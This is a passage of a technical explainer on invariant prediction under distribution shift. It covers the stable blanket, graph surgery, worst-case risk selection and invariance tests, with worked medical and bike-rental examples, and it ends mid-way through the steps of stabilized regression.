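### Why the stable blanket is invariant

Kühne and colleagues prove that the stable blanket blocks every path between E and the outcome. As before, the parents block every path that enters the outcome through them. For paths through a child, there are two cases:

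- **Through a struck child.** Like any path from E through a child, it contains a collider. The collider nearest the outcome is the struck child itself or one of its descendants. We have struck this collider and all its descendants, so we condition on none of them, and the path stays blocked.
- **Through a stable child.** If the child is not a collider on the path, conditioning on it blocks the path. If it is a collider, the next variable along the path is another of its parents. That variable cannot be E, because the child would then be a shifting child. It is therefore one of the other parents from step 3, and conditioning on it blocks the path.

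By the same argument, the set of all features that remain after step 2 is also invariant, although many of its subsets are not, as the example of X without C shows.

### How good is it?

Kühne and colleagues use this to compare the stable blanket with other predictors. Let f_SB be the conditional mean of the outcome given the stable blanket, and let f be any predictor that uses no struck features. Their Lemma 2 states that, in every environment e:

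Rₑ(f) ≥ Rₑ(f_SB)

The proof has three steps. First, the stable blanket and the full set of unstruck features are both invariant, so the conditional mean given either of them is the same function in every environment. Second, the unstruck features outside the stable blanket add no information about the outcome once we know the stable blanket, so the two conditional means are equal. Third, in any one environment, no function of a set of features has a lower risk than the conditional mean given those features. Like the earlier result for the Markov blanket, this one covers log loss.

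Because the parents are never struck, the stable blanket is at least as good as the parents in every environment, not just the worst one. The inequality also covers predictors that are not invariant, so even someone with unlimited diagnosed cases from the new hospital could not improve on f_SB without using a struck feature.

Pfister and colleagues had earlier proved, in their Theorem 3.5, that the stable blanket has the smallest mean squared error of all invariant sets when we average over the environments. A set of features is invariant if the conditional mean of the outcome given those features is the same in every environment. Their result follows from Lemma 2 if we assume faithfulness, which means that every independence in the data corresponds to blocked paths in the graph rather than to a numerical coincidence, such as two effects that cancel exactly. Under faithfulness, no invariant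 set contains a struck feature, so Lemma 2 applies to every invariant set in every environment, and the stable blanket therefore also has the lowest average error.

Both results apply to exact conditional means. A hospital with 200 patients has to estimate them, and a stable child that is only weakly related to sepsis may add more estimation error than information. Lemma 2 also doesn't cover predictors that use struck features. In our example, the predictor with all three features has an error of 0.33 at I = 0, lower than the stable blanket's 0.50.

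### Between the Markov blanket and the parents

The stable blanket always contains the outcome's parents and lies within the Markov blanket. According to Pfister and colleagues, it is the whole Markov blanket if nothing changes between environments, and only the parents if the environment acts on every variable except the outcome.

Under the formula, the extremes arise more easily than this, because only shifts in the outcome's children matter for step 2. If hospitals differ in their patients' immune status and in how many take blood thinners, but no child of sepsis has a changing mechanism, the Markov blanket is invariant and the analyst can use all of it. If every child shifts, the analyst can use only the parents, even if the parents never change.

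An analyst who restricts the predictor to the parents treats every effect as if it may shift. The stable blanket is more accurate because it also includes effects judged to have no arrow from E, but any of these judgements may be wrong. In our example, including X₃ does as much harm as including the monitor if X₃ shifts, whereas leaving it out when it is stable adds only 0.5 to the error.

### When the new environment adds arrows

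So far, the new environment could change a shifting variable's equation but not which variables enter it. In practice, it may change both. A new hospital might tell its doctors to order a culture whenever the INR is high, which adds the arrow INR → culture order to the graph. The analyst has only the training graph and cannot foresee every such rule.

Kühne and colleagues show that the training graph often suffices. Their Lemma 4 allows any variable with an arrow from E to acquire new direct causes, under two conditions:

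- None of the new causes is the outcome itself or a feature that step 2 struck out in the training graph.
- The new graph has no cycles.

The struck features and the stable blanket are then the same in both graphs. The new arrows cannot give a shifting child another descendant. If they did, some directed path from the child to the new descendant would use a new arrow. The first new arrow on that path would start at the child or at a variable that was already its descendant, which the first condition rules out. The stable children also keep the same parents, because new arrows enter only variables that the environment acts on.

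The rule about high INR satisfies both conditions, so INR remains safe to include. In the five-feature example, X₄ may start to depend on X₁ and X₃ without changing the stable blanket.

A different rule breaks the first condition. Suppose that prescribing habits also vary, so that E has an arrow into blood thinner. In the training graph, the stable blanket is still immune status, INR and blood thinner. But suppose the new hospital stops the drug whenever a doctor orders a culture, in case the patient needs an invasive procedure. The drug and the INR, which depends on it, are then descendants of the order, so only immune status is still safe to include. A patient may be off the drug because a doctor suspected sepsis, and how strongly being off it indicates sepsis depends on the hospital's ordering habits.

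Kühne and colleagues consider the first condition realistic when people choose an action before they see its consequences, as when they choose a treatment based on baseline measurements. It is less realistic when people act repeatedly and respond to earlier results. It is plausible to assume that the outcome does not become a new cause if nobody observes it until later, but not if people act on a confirmed diagnosis.

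When the first condition fails but the graph still has no cycles, the correct stable blanket is a subset of the one from the training graph, so the analyst may have included extra variables but cannot have missed any. The outcome's parents remain safe to include because no new arrow enters the outcome.

### Hidden common causes

The construction assumes that the graph contains every common cause of the recorded variables. *Stable Blanket with Hidden Variables and Cycles* (Xiang, 2026) extends the construction to graphs in which some common causes are hidden. A double arrow, as in X₁ ↔ X₂, means that the two recorded variables have a hidden common cause.

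Hidden causes enlarge the Markov blanket. A feature that shares a hidden cause with the outcome is informative about it even if neither affects the other. Xiang defines a variable's district as all the variables connected to it by a chain of double arrows. The Markov blanket then consists of the outcome's district, the districts of the outcome's children, and the parents of all the variables in these districts.

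Hidden causes also create new routes from E to the outcome's children, such as E → X₂ ↔ X₁ ← Y. Both X₁ and X₂ are colliders on this path, which is open only if we condition on each of them or on one of its descendants. The analyst can therefore block the path by leaving out either collider and its descendants. Xiang's procedure removes at least one suitable collider on every such route, along with its descendants, and then takes the Markov blanket of the outcome in what remains. Xiang calls the result a stable frontier. A collider that causes the outcome, for example, is unsuitable because removing it would discard information the predictor needs.

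Different choices can lead to different frontiers. In one of Xiang's graphs, which has eight features, one choice leaves the features numbered 1, 3, 4, 5 and 8, and another leaves 1, 5, 6 and 7. Kühne and colleagues show that the graph may not even determine which frontier predicts better. In their example, the outcome has variance 1 and the equations for the features are:

- X₁ := aY + N₁
- X₂ := I + N₂
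- X₃ := X₂ + N₃

All noise terms have variance 1. One hidden cause gives N₁ and N₂ a covariance of 0.5, and another does the same for N₃ and the outcome. The route from E is the same as above, so the analyst can keep either X₁ alone or both X₂ and X₃.

| Features kept | Error | a = 2 | a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 1/(1 + a²) | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| X₂, X₃ | 3/4 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The better choice depends on how strongly the outcome affects X₁, which the graph does not specify. Xiang suggests striking the collider farthest from the outcome, because this tends to leave more informative features. Here that means striking X₂ and keeping X₁, which is the worse choice when a = 0.5.

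No invariant set contains both X₁ and X₂. Still, a predictor that uses X₁ and the difference X₃ − X₂ is safe in this example, because the shift cancels in the difference. Its error is 3/(3a² + 4), or about 0.19 at a = 2 and 0.63 at a = 0.5, which is lower than the error of either set. Selecting whole features can therefore miss a safe combination of them. The cancellation depends on X₃ following X₂ one for one in every environment.

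Xiang uses the name stable blanket only when all choices lead to the same frontier. This happens, for example, when no route of this kind exists from E to a child of the outcome, in which case the frontier is the full Markov blanket. Even when the frontier is not unique, part of the earlier guarantee still holds. Kühne and colleagues prove that each frontier has the lowest risk in every environment among predictors that use only the features left after striking, which include the parents.

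Some graphs have no invariant set. The earlier example of unrecorded frailty is one, because leaving out immune status does not help either. It leaves the path E → immune status → sepsis open. Xiang's main results exclude this case by assuming that the environment does not act directly on any variable in the outcome's district.

### Feedback between variables

Many biological and economic systems contain feedback, which the acyclic graphs above cannot represent. Doctors adjust the dose of a blood thinner according to the INR, and the dose changes the INR. If the record has only one value for the dose and one for the INR, the graph has a cycle.

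Xiang treats all variables that can reach one another along arrows as a single unit, called a strongly connected component. The three steps apply to these components. If the environment acts on any member of a component that contains a child of the outcome, we exclude the whole component and everything downstream of it. The results assume that the environment does not act on the outcome's own component and that the equations in each component have a unique solution.

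Using the stable blanket instead of the Markov blanket can remove many features. In Xiang's example with ten features, the Markov blanket contains eight and the stable blanket only three, because the environment acts on a component that contains a child of the outcome.

Feedback also changes whether INR is safe to include. Without feedback, INR was safe if the blood thinner was recorded, even if prescribing habits varied. With feedback, INR and dose form one component. If dosing rules differ between hospitals, the environment acts on this component, so we exclude both variables. The pair might still be invariant for particular equations, but the graph no longer guarantees it.

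### When the record contains only proxies

Medical records usually contain proxies for the variables in a causal graph, such as a prescription instead of the amount of a drug in the blood, or a questionnaire answer instead of actual exposure. Including a proxy for a cause removes only part of the problem that including the cause itself would remove.

Consider again the child X := Y + C + N, whose other parent C shifts by m. Suppose the analyst observes X but, in place of C, has only W := C + U, where U is independent unit noise. The best predictor in the training environment is 0.4X − 0.2W, and its error after the shift is 0.6 + 0.04m². This error grows much more slowly with the shift than the error from using X alone, which is 2/3 + m²/9, but it still grows without limit. If the analyst could use C itself along with X, the error would always be 1/2.

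The same thing happens to the outcome's parents. Suppose Y := X₁ + N_Y and the mean of X₁ shifts by s, but the record contains only the questionnaire answer W := X₁ + U. Conditioning on W does not block the path E → X₁ → Y, so W is not an invariant set. The best predictor from W in training is W/2, and its error in the new environment is 1.5 + s²/4.

A stable effect is especially useful here. If the record also contains X₃ := Y + N₃, the best predictor in training is 0.2W + 0.6X₃, with an error of 0.6 + 0.04s². At s = 5, the error is 1.6 with the effect and 7.75 without it. The effect depends on the actual value of the outcome, including the part of the shift that the questionnaire misses. Leaving out the effects can therefore make a predictor less robust when causes are poorly measured.

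Proxies of effects need the same scrutiny as the effects themselves. A noisy reading of a stable child is safe if the measurement process is the same in every environment and the child has no unrecorded parents that shift. A composite score can mix safe and unsafe effects. For example, a severity score that adds points for a high INR and for every test doctors order is a descendant of a shifting child, so step 2 excludes it. The analyst can still use the INR, which is the safe part, but only if the record also lists it separately.

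## Can any predictor beat the stable blanket in the worst case?

The guarantee for the stable blanket covers only predictors that ignore the struck features, which are the shifting children and everything downstream of them. A predictor that uses struck features can have lower error in some environments, as the three-feature predictor did when the monitor was accurate. Whether it can also have lower worst-case risk depends on which environments are possible.

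Rojas-Carulla and co-authors proved an early result of this kind in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* (2018). As Kühne and colleagues describe it, the theorem covers every joint distribution in which the outcome has the same distribution given an invariant set of features S. Over all of these distributions, the conditional mean given S has the smallest worst-case squared error of any predictor, including predictors that use features outside S. The theorem holds because all features outside S are useless in some of these distributions. Kühne and colleagues extend the result to classification and to other losses, such as log loss.

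The theorem does not determine which invariant set to use. In the linear example with the parent X₁, the shifting monitor X₂ and the stable child X₃, if only X₂ shifts, then the empty set, {X₁} and {X₁, X₃} are all invariant. Their predictors have errors of 2, 1 and 1/2, respectively, yet each is worst-case optimal by the theorem.

There is no contradiction, because the family of distributions depends on the set. The family for X₁ alone includes environments in which X₃ is pure noise, even though the analyst has assumed that the mechanism of X₃ never changes. We have to fix the environments before comparing the predictors.

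### When the stable blanket is optimal

Kühne and colleagues do this in their Theorem 5. Under either of two assumptions, they prove that every predictor f satisfies:

supₑ Rₑ(f) ≥ supₑ Rₑ(f_SB)

Let D be the struck features and U the unstruck ones. The first assumption, A1, requires that for every possible environment e there is another possible environment e′ with two properties:

- The features in the stable blanket have the same joint distribution in e and e′.
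- In e′, the outcome is independent of X_D given X_U.

In other words, some environment makes the struck features useless to anyone who has the unstruck ones, and does so without disturbing the stable blanket. The proof then takes three steps:

1. In e′, the best predictor from all features is f_SB, because the struck features add nothing. Hence Rₑ′(f) ≥ Rₑ′(f_SB).
2. The stable blanket has the same distribution in e and e′, and the outcome given the stable blanket does too. Hence Rₑ′(f_SB) = Rₑ(f_SB).
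3. The worst-case risk of f is therefore at least Rₑ(f_SB). This is true for every e, so it is also true for the e in which f_SB does worst.

The second assumption, A2, implies the first and is easier to check. It has a condition on the graph and a condition on the environments. If C is the set of shifting children, the graph must satisfy:

CH(Y) ∩ DE(C) ⊆ C

DE(C) is the set of descendants of the shifting children. The condition means that any child of the outcome that is downstream of a shifting child must itself be a shifting child. The condition on the environments is that for every e there is an e′ that replaces all shifting children with independent noise and leaves every other mechanism as it was in e.

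The original sepsis example meets the graph condition because the only feature downstream of the culture order is the charge, which is not a child of sepsis. The environment e′ would be a hospital that orders cultures at random, so that neither the order nor the charge is evidence of sepsis. A2 requires only that at least one possible hospital be like this. If doctors everywhere order more cultures for patients with sepsis, A2 fails, and giving the order a little weight may lower the worst-case risk, as it did for the monitor with a limited shift.

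Kühne and colleagues consider A2 plausible when the outcome's children are sensor readings or patients' answers to questionnaires, and a change in one does not affect the others. Such a change could be a sensor breaking or a patient answering at random.

Considering the useless environment also protects against predictors that look stable in training. Suppose a monitor on the patient reads A := Y + I + N₁ and a second monitor, on a reference signal, reads B := I + N₂, where I is an offset. The outcome Y has no causes, and all noise terms have variance 1. The offset cancels in A − B, so the predictor (A − B)/3 has an error of 2/3 in every training environment. The stable blanket is empty, so its predictor is always 0 and has an error of 1. But if the patient's monitor breaks and A becomes pure noise, the error of (A − B)/3 rises to 1 + (2 + I²)/9, which is 4/3 at I = 1.

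No predictor can beat the stable blanket in the worst case if the environments can come arbitrarily close to making the features it leaves out useless. In the example with only X₁ and X₂, the more the monitor's offset varies from patient to patient, the less any predictor can gain from the reading. If this variation has no limit, no predictor has a lower worst-case risk than the one that uses only the parent.

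### A struck feature that stays informative

The graph condition excludes a case in which dropping every descendant of a shifting child from the predictors is a mistake. Kühne and colleagues give an example with binary variables, which we can read as a choice between two medical tests. Half of all patients have an infection. Doctors give each patient either a laboratory test, which is always right, or a quick test, which is wrong with probability p = 0.1. How they choose differs between hospitals and may depend on whether the patient is infected.

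The choice of test is a shifting child of the infection. The result depends on the infection and the test in the same way at every hospital. Step 2 still removes the result along with the choice, because the result is a descendant of the choice. This leaves no variables to predict from, so the stable-blanket predictor gives every patient a probability of 0.5 and has a Brier score of 0.25 at every hospital.

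Now consider a predictor that uses both struck features:

| Test | Result | Predicted probability of infection |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | Negative | 0 |
| Laboratory | Positive | 1 |
| Quick | Negative | 0.1 |
| Quick | Positive | 0.9 |

It makes no error on patients who had the laboratory test. For those who had the quick test, the expected squared error is:

0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09

This predictor's risk at a hospital is 0.09 times the share of patients who get the quick test, so it is never above 0.09. It beats the stable blanket in every environment. If some hospital uses only the quick test, no predictor can have a risk below 0.09 there, so this one is worst-case optimal.

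The predictor's features do not form an invariant set. Suppose doctors at one hospital give the quick test to 10% of infected patients and 90% of the others. Only half of the patients with a positive quick test are infected, but the predictor gives each of them a 0.9 probability of infection. Its risk at this hospital is still only 0.045, because most test results are correct regardless of which patients get the quick test. Using an unstable feature can therefore cause much less error than discarding it.

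The results would also remain useful if the tests were assigned at random, so the second half of A2 can hold while the theorem's conclusion fails. The time until a patient receives antibiotics, which we excluded earlier, has the same position in its graph as the test result has here, so excluding it might make predictions much worse.

For regression with squared loss, Kühne and colleagues prove that for every graph that violates the condition, one can construct equations and environments so that some predictor beats the stable blanket in all of those environments. But every graph also has equations for which the stable blanket is optimal, for example when the outcome is an exact function of its parents. So when the condition fails, the graph alone does not determine whether another predictor can beat the stable blanket.

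### Graph surgery

The better predictor in the two-test example is an instance of a general method, the graph surgery estimator, which Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria (2019), in *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift*, introduced. It predicts as if someone had set the shifting variables from outside, regardless of the patient's condition. Causal models write such an intervention as do(·). For the two tests, the method computes:

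P(infection | result, do(test)) ∝ P(infection) × P(result | infection, test)

The right-hand side contains the infection rate and the accuracy of the test, which are the same at every hospital, but not the probability that a doctor chooses a particular test for an infected patient, which is the part that varies. With p = 0.1, the formula gives exactly the predictions in the table.

In general, the method works as follows:

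1. Mark the set M of variables whose mechanisms may change, and delete every arrow into them.
2. Choose a set Z of other features and consider P(Y | Z, do(M)), with the variables in M set to the values actually observed for the patient.
3. Check whether this distribution is identifiable, meaning that one can compute it from ordinary training data. Hidden common causes can make this impossible. An existing procedure, the ID algorithm, either returns a formula that contains only observable probabilities or fails.
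4. Repeat for every possible Z, fit the identifiable candidates, and select the one with the lowest loss on held-out data from the training environment.

Subbaswamy and colleagues prove that every predictor surgery returns is unaffected by changes in the marked mechanisms, and that surgery fails only if no such predictor exists. The candidates always include the conditional distribution of the outcome given an invariant set, so surgery works wherever an invariant set exists. It also works in some cases where the only invariant set is the empty set.

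Their main example is the diagnosis of lung cancer from chest pain and aspirin use. Cancer causes pain and aspirin relieves it. Smoking, which the data do not record, raises the risk of cancer and also leads doctors to prescribe aspirin, under policies that differ between hospitals. Conditioning on either aspirin or pain opens the path E → aspirin ← smoking → cancer, so only the empty set is invariant, and it gives every patient the same probability. Surgery can use both features:

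P(cancer | pain, do(aspirin)) ∝ P(cancer) × P(pain | cancer, aspirin)

Suppose 1% of patients have lung cancer. Chest pain affects 40% of patients with cancer and 10% of the others without aspirin, and 30% and 3% with it. For a patient with chest pain, the surgery estimator gives a 3.9% probability of cancer without aspirin and 9.2% with it, because pain that persists despite aspirin is stronger evidence of cancer. The estimator ignores the fact that patients on aspirin are more often smokers, because the strength of that association depends on the prescribing policy.

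Surgery can return a predictor even when the outcome's own mechanism changes, which leaves no set of features invariant. It then treats the outcome as one of the variables set from outside and drops the factor P(cancer). Without this factor, a patient in our example who is in pain and takes no aspirin would get a cancer probability of 0.4/(0.4 + 0.1), or 80%, although only 1% of patients have cancer. The predictor is stable, but its output is not a realistic probability unless the analyst has another source for the base rate.

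Surgery can also help when the outcome has hidden causes. In the earlier example, unrecorded frailty affects both immune status and sepsis, and no invariant set exists. Suppose immune status affects sepsis only through the number of minor infections, which is recorded. For each number of infections, surgery estimates the risk of sepsis separately for patients with weak and normal immune systems. It then averages the two risks, weighting them by how common each immune status is in the training data. Subbaswamy and colleagues prove that this predictor is worst-case optimal under squared loss.

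Their optimality theorems consider the surgery predictor that conditions on all the features outside M. If it is identifiable, it has the lowest worst-case squared error over all possible changes to the marked mechanisms, provided that it meets one of two conditions:

- It equals the ordinary conditional distribution of the outcome given some set of features.
- Its predictions do not depend on the values of the variables in M.

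This predictor is identical to the stable-blanket predictor when there are no hidden common causes and Kühne and colleagues' graph condition holds. The two predictors can therefore differ only when there are hidden common causes, or when the outcome has a child with a fixed mechanism downstream of a child whose mechanism shifts.

### Tests of graph surgery

Subbaswamy and colleagues first simulated the lung-cancer example with linear equations. They varied the effect of smoking on aspirin use and compared surgery with ordinary least squares and with causal transfer learning, Rojas-Carulla and co-authors' method of searching for an invariant set. Surgery used 1,000 cases from one environment, and the other two methods used 10,000 cases from ten. They evaluated each method in 100 new environments and repeated the whole procedure 500 times.

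Least squares had the lowest error near the training environments, but its error grew quickly as the effect of smoking on aspirin use moved away from the training values. Surgery's error stayed low throughout. Causal transfer learning should have chosen the empty set, but in 70% of the runs it kept all the features, which made it equivalent to least squares. In a second simulation, where the effect of smoking on cancer varied instead, it kept all the features in 60% of the runs, and surgery was again the only consistently stable method. Surgery had the advantage of being given the true graph in both simulations.

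For a test on real data, they predicted hourly bicycle rentals from temperature, perceived temperature, humidity and wind speed. The dataset has 17,379 records from two years. They held out one season at a time and trained on the other three seasons of the same year. The true graph is unknown, so they assumed one in which the mechanisms for temperature, humidity and wind change with the season. The table gives the mean squared error for the square root of the rental count.

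| Held-out season | Least squares | Anchor regression | Causal transfer learning | Graph surgery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1, season 1 | 20.8 | 20.5 | 42.2 | 20.7 |
| Year 1, season 2 | 23.2 | 23.2 | 29.9 | 23.8 |
| Year 1, season 3 | 32.2 | 31.4 | 32.2 | 29.9 |
| Year 1, season 4 | 29.2 | 29.1 | 29.1 | 28.2 |
| Year 2, season 1 | 32.5 | 32.2 | 32.6 | 36.1 |
| Year 2, season 2 | 39.3 | 39.2 | 46.1 | 39.5 |
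| Year 2, season 3 | 47.7 | 46.7 | 48.2 | 54.8 |
| Year 2, season 4 | 46.2 | 46.0 | 46.1 | 44.4 |

Surgery had the lowest error in three of the eight tests. Subbaswamy and colleagues point out that it tended to beat least squares in the seasons where least squares did badly, and it did in three of the four they name. But surgery also had the highest error in the table, 54.8, and its average error of 34.7 was slightly worse than the 33.9 of least squares. Anchor regression had the lowest average, 33.5, and the lowest maximum. Surgery may have fallen short because the seasons differ too little for full protection to be worthwhile, or because the assumed graph is wrong. The data do not distinguish between these explanations.

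### When training loss selects the wrong predictor

The fourth step of graph surgery selects the candidate with the lowest loss in the training environment. Every candidate is stable in the sense that its formula remains valid, but its error can still differ between environments. The selected candidate may therefore have a higher worst-case risk than another.

Kühne and colleagues construct such a case on the same graph as the two-test example. We can think of it as a sensor that is sometimes switched off. The outcome is −1, 0 or 1, each with probability 1/3. When the sensor is on, it shows 0 if the outcome is −1, and 1 otherwise. When it is off, it shows 0 or 1 at random. The rule for switching it on changes between environments:

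- **Training:** the sensor is on in 3/4 of the cases with outcome −1 or 1, and in 1/4 of those with outcome 0.
- **Environment 1:** it is on only when the outcome is 0.
- **Environment 2:** it is always off.

Surgery has two candidate predictors. The first, which is also the stable-blanket predictor, uses neither feature and always predicts 0. The second predicts 0 when the sensor is off, −1 when it is on and shows 0, and 1/2 when it is on and shows 1. The last value is the average of the two outcomes that make the sensor show 1.

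| Predictor | Training | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 (stable blanket) | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Surgery with the sensor | 1/4 | 3/4 | 2/3 | 3/4 |
| −1 if the sensor is on and shows 0, otherwise 0 | 5/12 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The selection rule chooses the surgery predictor that uses the sensor, because its training error is 1/4 instead of 2/3. But in environment 1, this predictor outputs 1/2 whenever the sensor is on, even though the outcome is always 0 in that case. Its worst-case error is 3/4.

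This does not contradict Subbaswamy and colleagues' theorems, because neither of their conditions holds. The prediction depends on the shifting variable, whether the sensor is on, and does not equal an ordinary conditional distribution. Assumption A1 of Kühne and colleagues does hold. In environment 2 the sensor is always off and its reading is a coin toss, so the struck features are useless and no predictor can have an error below 2/3. The graph is the same as in the two-test example, but in that example even the quick test remained informative.

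We added the predictor in the third row of the table. It uses the sensor only when the sensor is on and shows 0, which proves that the outcome is −1 under any switching rule. This never increases the error, and in training it lowers the error from 2/3 to 5/12. The stable blanket is worst-case optimal here, but this predictor is at least as good in every environment and better in some. Minimising the worst-case risk does not distinguish between the two, and surgery cannot select the better one because its candidates are whole conditional distributions for different sets of features.

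An analyst who considers environment 1 very unlikely could reasonably give the worst case less weight and prefer the surgery predictor. Its error is 1/12 higher than the stable blanket's in environment 1 but 5/12 lower in training.

### Comparing predictors by their worst-case risk

An analyst who does want the lowest worst-case risk can estimate it for each candidate and compare. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2023) developed a method for this in *Which Invariance Should We Transfer?*. They first check the same graph condition as in A2, which is whether the outcome has a child that does not shift itself but is downstream of a child that does. They prove that if there is no such child, the surgery predictor with all the stable features has the lowest worst-case risk of all surgery predictors. If there is one, they compare the candidates.

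The comparison relies on a theorem about what the worst environment looks like. Liu and colleagues prove that a surgery predictor's worst-case squared error occurs when each shifting variable is a fixed function of its parents, with no randomness. In the sensor example, the only parent is the outcome, so we can find the worst function by hand:

- If the outcome is −1, the surgery predictor's squared error is 1 with the sensor off and 0 with it on.
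- If the outcome is 0, the error is 0 with the sensor off and 1/4 with it on.
- If the outcome is 1, the error is 1 with the sensor off and 1/4 with it on.

The worst rule therefore switches the sensor on only when the outcome is 0, as in environment 1. The average error is (1 + 1/4 + 1)/3 = 3/4, which is higher than the 2/3 from always predicting 0, so the method correctly selects the stable blanket. In the two-test example, the same comparison is 0.09 against 0.25, and the method again makes the better choice by selecting the surgery predictor.

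With many variables, there are too many functions to list, so Liu and colleagues use a neural network that computes values for the shifting variables from their parents. For each candidate set of features, they train the network to maximize the prediction error, then choose the set whose maximum error is smallest. The theory assumes that the outcome's mechanism is fixed, that there are no hidden common causes, and that every mechanism that may change in future already changes between the training environments.

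The number of candidates is a practical obstacle, because 25 stable features have 2²⁵, or about 34 million, subsets. But many subsets give the same predictor. For example, if immune status and INR already make the charge uninformative about sepsis, adding the charge changes nothing. Liu and colleagues group such subsets together and evaluate one from each group. In their application to Alzheimer's disease, this left 25,307 groups and reduced the estimated computing time from 6.4 years to 42 hours. The number of groups grows polynomially if most variables in the graph lie on a few long chains, but it can grow exponentially in denser graphs. According to Kühne and colleagues, *Finding Invariant Predictors Efficiently via Causal Structure* (Lee, Rahman and Kocaoglu, 2023) extends graph surgery with a greedy algorithm that always runs in polynomial time, but does not prove that the resulting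 predictor is worst-case optimal.

Liu and colleagues tested their method on simulated data from 20 environments, ten for training and ten for testing. When the graph condition held, their method and graph surgery had the same largest test error, 0.926, as the theory predicts. When the condition failed, the largest test error was 1.079 for their method, 1.101 for graph surgery and 1.861 for a predictor that used all the features. A variant of invariant risk minimisation also reached 1.079, so the method's advantage in simulation was small.

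The difference was larger for Alzheimer's disease. The task was to predict a score for how well patients manage everyday activities, mainly from the volumes of 22 brain regions. Liu and colleagues divided 757 samples into seven age groups, trained on four groups and tested on the other three, and repeated this three times with different groups. In the graph they learned from the data, the brain regions are effects of the disease's severity, as measured by the score, and the hippocampus is among the regions whose mechanisms change with age. The graph condition does not hold because the medial temporal lobe is downstream of a shifting child and is also a direct effect of the score.

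| Method | Largest error over the held-out age groups |
|---|---|
| All features | 1.399 |
| Parents of the outcome | 1.176 |
| Anchor regression | 1.138 |
| Graph surgery, selected by training loss | 1.069 |
| Graph surgery, selected by estimated worst-case risk | 0.890 |

The last two methods choose from the same kind of predictor but differ in how they select, so the gap between 1.069 and 0.890 is evidence for selecting by worst-case risk. Candidate subsets with lower validation loss tended to have higher error in the worst age group. But the experiment had only three repetitions, and the smallest age group contained 27 samples, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. The held-out groups also differed only in age, whereas the estimated worst-case risk covers any change in the shifting mechanisms, including changes more extreme than any in these data.

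## How can stable effects be found when the causal graph is unknown?

So far, the analyst has used a causal graph to identify the safe features, but often nobody knows the graph. Suppose the analyst has patient records with confirmed outcomes from several hospitals, knows which hospital each record came from, and has no data from the hospital that will use the predictor. The analyst can then test any set of features for invariance by checking whether the outcome's relation to those features is the same at all the training hospitals. The stable blanket should pass this test, and a set that contains a shifting child should fail it.

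### Finding causes and finding predictors

Peters and colleagues developed this idea to discover causes. Their method, invariant causal prediction, tests every subset of the features for invariance and reports only the features that belong to every accepted subset. If the test wrongly rejects an invariant set at most 5% of the time, then with probability at least 95%, all the reported features are direct causes of the outcome. The direct causes form an invariant set, so the test accepts that set with at least this probability, and when it does, every reported feature must belong to it.

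Rojas-Carulla and co-authors used the same tests for prediction. They chose the accepted set with the lowest prediction error, rather than the intersection of all accepted sets. The chosen set may contain effects of the outcome.

We compare the two methods in the linear example with the parent X₁, the shifting child X₂ and the stable child X₃. Suppose the test makes no mistakes. The table shows which sets it accepts when the training hospitals differ only in X₂ and when they also differ in X₁. The errors are for an environment without shifts.

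| Features in the set | Error | Only X₂ shifts | X₁ and X₂ shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | Accepted | Rejected |
| X₁ | 1 | Accepted | Accepted |
| X₃ | 0.67 | Accepted | Rejected |
| X₁, X₃ | 0.50 | Accepted | Accepted |
| Any set with X₂ | 0.33 or more | Rejected | Rejected |

If only X₂ shifts, the accepted sets have no feature in common, so invariant causal prediction reports no causes. If X₁ shifts too, it correctly reports X₁. The search for the best predictor selects X₁ and X₃ in both cases. *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (Gu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) notes that invariant causal prediction easily returns the empty set when the environments differ in too few ways. An empty set is acceptable if the aim is to avoid false claims about causes, but it is inadequate for prediction.

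Choosing the most predictive accepted set leads to the stable blanket only if every instability shows up in the training environments. Pfister and colleagues make this precise by requiring that, whenever a source of shifts is still associated with the outcome given a set of features, the outcome's conditional mean given those features differs between at least two training environments. Kühne and colleagues point out that a set can be invariant in training but not after deployment, even with unlimited data, so they regard the selected sets as proxies for the stable blanket.

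### What an invariance test compares

For linear models with normally distributed noise, Pfister and colleagues suggest two tests. The Chow test fits a separate regression in each of two environments and checks whether the coefficients are equal. With more than two environments, the analyst must compare pairs and correct for the number of comparisons. The other test checks whether the residuals, the differences between the actual and predicted outcomes, have the same distribution in every environment, for example the same mean.

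Kühne and colleagues describe further tests for yes-or-no outcomes. One checks whether a classifier predicts the outcome better when given the environment as well as the features. Another checks whether adding the outcome to the features helps predict which environment a record came from.

The choice of test matters because each test detects only certain changes. Suppose X₂ := Y + N₂ at one hospital and X₂ := −Y + N₂ at another, and all variables have mean zero. The residuals of any linear predictor then average zero at both hospitals, so comparing average residuals would miss the reversed relation between Y and X₂, but the Chow test would detect it.

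The coefficients can also agree by coincidence. In an example from Gu and colleagues, the outcome has variance 1 and a single effect:

- X₂ := sY + N₂

The slope s is 1/2 in one environment and 2 in the other, and N₂ has variance 1. The best coefficient for predicting Y from X₂ is s/(1 + s²), which is 0.4 in both environments. There is therefore no difference in coefficients for the Chow test to detect, although X₂ responds to Y four times as strongly in the second environment. On average, X₂ also predicts Y as well as Y's parent does, with errors of 0.8 and 0.2 compared with 0.5 in both environments for the parent. But in a new environment with s = −1, the error from predicting Y with 0.4X₂ is 2.12.

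A test that also compared the variance of the residuals would reject X₂ here, and so would the Chow test given a third environment with any other slope. Such exact coincidences are rare. Gu and colleagues cite an earlier theorem showing that they have probability 0 if the changes are drawn at random from a suitable distribution. But with finite data, a near-coincidence can be as hard to detect as an exact one.

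### Stabilized regression

A search that relies on one selected set can fail badly because of a single wrong test result. Pfister and colleagues therefore developed stabilized regression, which averages the predictions from many sets. It has four steps:

1. **Screening.** Testing all subsets becomes infeasible with more than about 15 features, which already have 32,768 subsets. The analyst first discards features that seem irrelevant, using either their correlations with the outcome or the lasso, a regression method that sets many coefficients to zero. If too many subsets remain, the analyst draws a random sample of them. About 1,000 were often enough in practice.
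2. **Stability score.** For each subset, the analyst fits a regression to the pooled data and tests the subset for invariance. The p-value is the score, and the analyst keeps the subsets whose p-value is above a cutoff, such as 0.01.
3. **Prediction score.** The analyst finds the stable subset with the lowest mean squared error and recomputes this error on many bootstrap samples, which are random draws with replacement from the data. The cutoff is the error that the best subset exceeds in only 1% of these samples. Any stable subset with a lower error than this remains.
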